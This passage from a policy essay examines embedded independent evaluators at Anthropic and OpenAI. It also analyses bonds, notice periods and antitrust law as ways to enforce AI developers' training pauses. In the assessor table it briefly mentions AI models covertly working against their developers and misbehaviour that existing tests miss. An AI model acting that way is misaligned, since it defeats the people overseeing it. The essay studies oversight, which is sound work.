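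Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

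Anthropic had a broader right to redact the assessment that METR published in November, and could remove anything that was not public. METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removals and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

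That falls well short of what Cotra had proposed in September. She wanted evaluators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Competitors could also use the details to copy safety methods that worked. This benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because the same details may help a competitor build more capable models.

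OpenAI chose four assessors in November. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

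| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
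| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report under its own editorial control, with redactions and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The restriction on Transluce matters for halts because a developer that pauses training is usually working on an unreleased model. Transluce could report a problem in such a model to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings, but not to the public. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

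Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

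The main objection also applies to Anthropic's more generous arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

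In its November review, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, so its ties to the company did not prevent an unwelcome finding. But METR still could not order Anthropic to do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such work may achieve little if a company gives the findings little weight in its decisions. A law could guarantee evaluators' access, and a developer could commit to stopping whenever they found that a model had crossed a threshold.

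### Penalties and bonds agreed in advance

A bond would put the penalty in someone else's hands before any breach. Tarn Labs, the invented developer, gains $100 million by ignoring a 100-day halt and loses $30 million in customers and staff. A penalty deters it only if p × F is more than the remaining $70 million. If Tarn sees a 20 per cent chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed

$70 million ÷ 0.2 = $350 million

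Now suppose that Tarn deposits the money with a bank, which must pay it to the health fund as soon as an outside evaluator reports that Tarn has ignored the trigger. Tarn can no longer count on years of litigation before it pays, so the chance of losing the money might rise to 90 per cent. The bond then has to exceed only

$70 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ $78 million

A bond can therefore be much smaller than a fine and deter just as well. It also works faster, because the bank already has the money and Tarn would have to sue to get it back. None of the AI developers' halts in these cases had a bond behind it.

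Alaga and Schuett raise the objection that a developer can pay any contractual penalty and carry on. If Tarn's new model earned $3 million a day instead of $1 million, Tarn would gain $300 million by continuing and would do better to give up the $78 million. They reply that penalties can be large and tied to revenue. Tarn could top up the bond every quarter as its sales grew. But as with Genzyme's revenue penalty, a company with a high enough profit margin could still afford to carry on.

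A penalty in a private contract may also be unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from ignoring an AI halt trigger is very hard to estimate. A consent decree or a statute would avoid this problem because both can impose penalties meant to punish.

Alaga and Schuett also suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a developer's computing power if it broke one. This is the closest AI equivalent to Erie Coke's sewer connection, a service the operator needs every day and someone else controls. But cloud companies earn money from the training runs they would have to stop. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. A legal duty to cut off the service would make it harder for them to ignore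 a breach, though a developer with its own data centres could still carry on.

### A bar on late amendments

A penalty can't enforce a halt commitment if the company can rewrite the commitment first. Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before it had to meet that standard, and OpenAI set the requirements for a Critical model when it already had one waiting for release.

One way to stop a company from raising its limit to avoid a halt is to freeze the limit once a model comes near it. Tarn must halt if its volunteers succeed on more than ten laboratory tasks, so the freeze could begin at six. From then on, Tarn could lower the limit but not raise it. However, a company usually knows roughly how capable its next model will be, so if Tarn expects to reach six next month, it can raise the limit this month.

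A notice period is harder to evade. Any change that loosened the promise would take effect only after a set time, for example twelve months, while stricter rules could apply at once. Under such a rule, the pause promise that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 would have bound it until February 2027. In November 2026 the company said it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, and reaching that kind of threshold might have stopped training under the old policy. Anthropic had redefined the threshold in the meantime, so the old policy might not have required a pause, but the company would have had to argue that it didn't apply.

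The main objection to barring amendments is that it also keeps bad rules in place. Even Habryka, who criticised Anthropic for breaking its word, thought the old policy was unworkable. Alaga and Schuett warn that "dangerous capabilities" are very difficult to define in a precise and future-proof way, and they count flexibility among the advantages of voluntary pausing.

An outside body could approve urgent corrections. Tarn would have to show, for example, that its laboratory tasks no longer resembled the hard steps of making a weapon. Citing a rival's progress would not be enough, because Tarn had expected that progress when it made the promise. Judges already apply a similar test to companies that want to change a consent decree. The bar would also have to be written into a contract, a decree or a law, because a company could delete it from its own policy.

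### Pausing only if others pause

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, so several people in the industry want everyone to stop together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 statement by Anthropic's research institute that the company expected to slow down or pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a related statement in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, should it ever become necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

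A conditional pause holds only if the companies can catch each other cheating. Suppose Tarn and a rival both stop, and Tarn secretly restarts. It gains $2 million a day until the rival finds out and restarts too, but it loses $30 million in customers and staff once people learn it cheated. Even without a fine, Tarn loses money if the rival finds out in less than 15 days. If the rival takes 100 days, Tarn comes out $170 million ahead.

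Alaga and Schuett described how such a pause might work. An evaluator tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

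There are four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the risk that each would break US competition law.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who approves restart | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Developers together | High |
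| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than for an agreement |
| Required pausing | Auditor | Regulator | Regulator | Largely removed |

The antitrust problem comes from the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A promise by rivals to stop developing and selling products looks very much like an agreement to limit output. A purely voluntary pause is fairly safe because it involves no agreement. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

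Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as one. In a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, where a catastrophe could harm people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company that relied on their sympathy could face years of litigation, including class actions, and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

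A mutual auditor reduces the risk because each developer signs a contract with the auditor and none with its rivals, but some risk remains because one company's failed test would still limit another's output. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. He considered this unlikely in the near term. New federal guidelines could help sooner by explaining when a court should weigh a safety pause on its merits. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

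Companies could also misuse a joint pause. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because it would stop the leaders, and a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors. To prevent this, Alaga and Schuett propose running the tests openly and protecting whistleblowers. Giving the decision to a single auditor would also help, but developers may be reluctant to let one organisation's judgement cost them billions of dollars.

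Part of the mutual auditor version already exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR now has people working inside Anthropic and has an agreement to place people at OpenAI. It could probably tell each company whether the other had stopped, if both gave it permission and enough access. But neither company has agreed to stop when METR says that the other's model is dangerous, and their lawyers might advise against such an agreement under current antitrust law.
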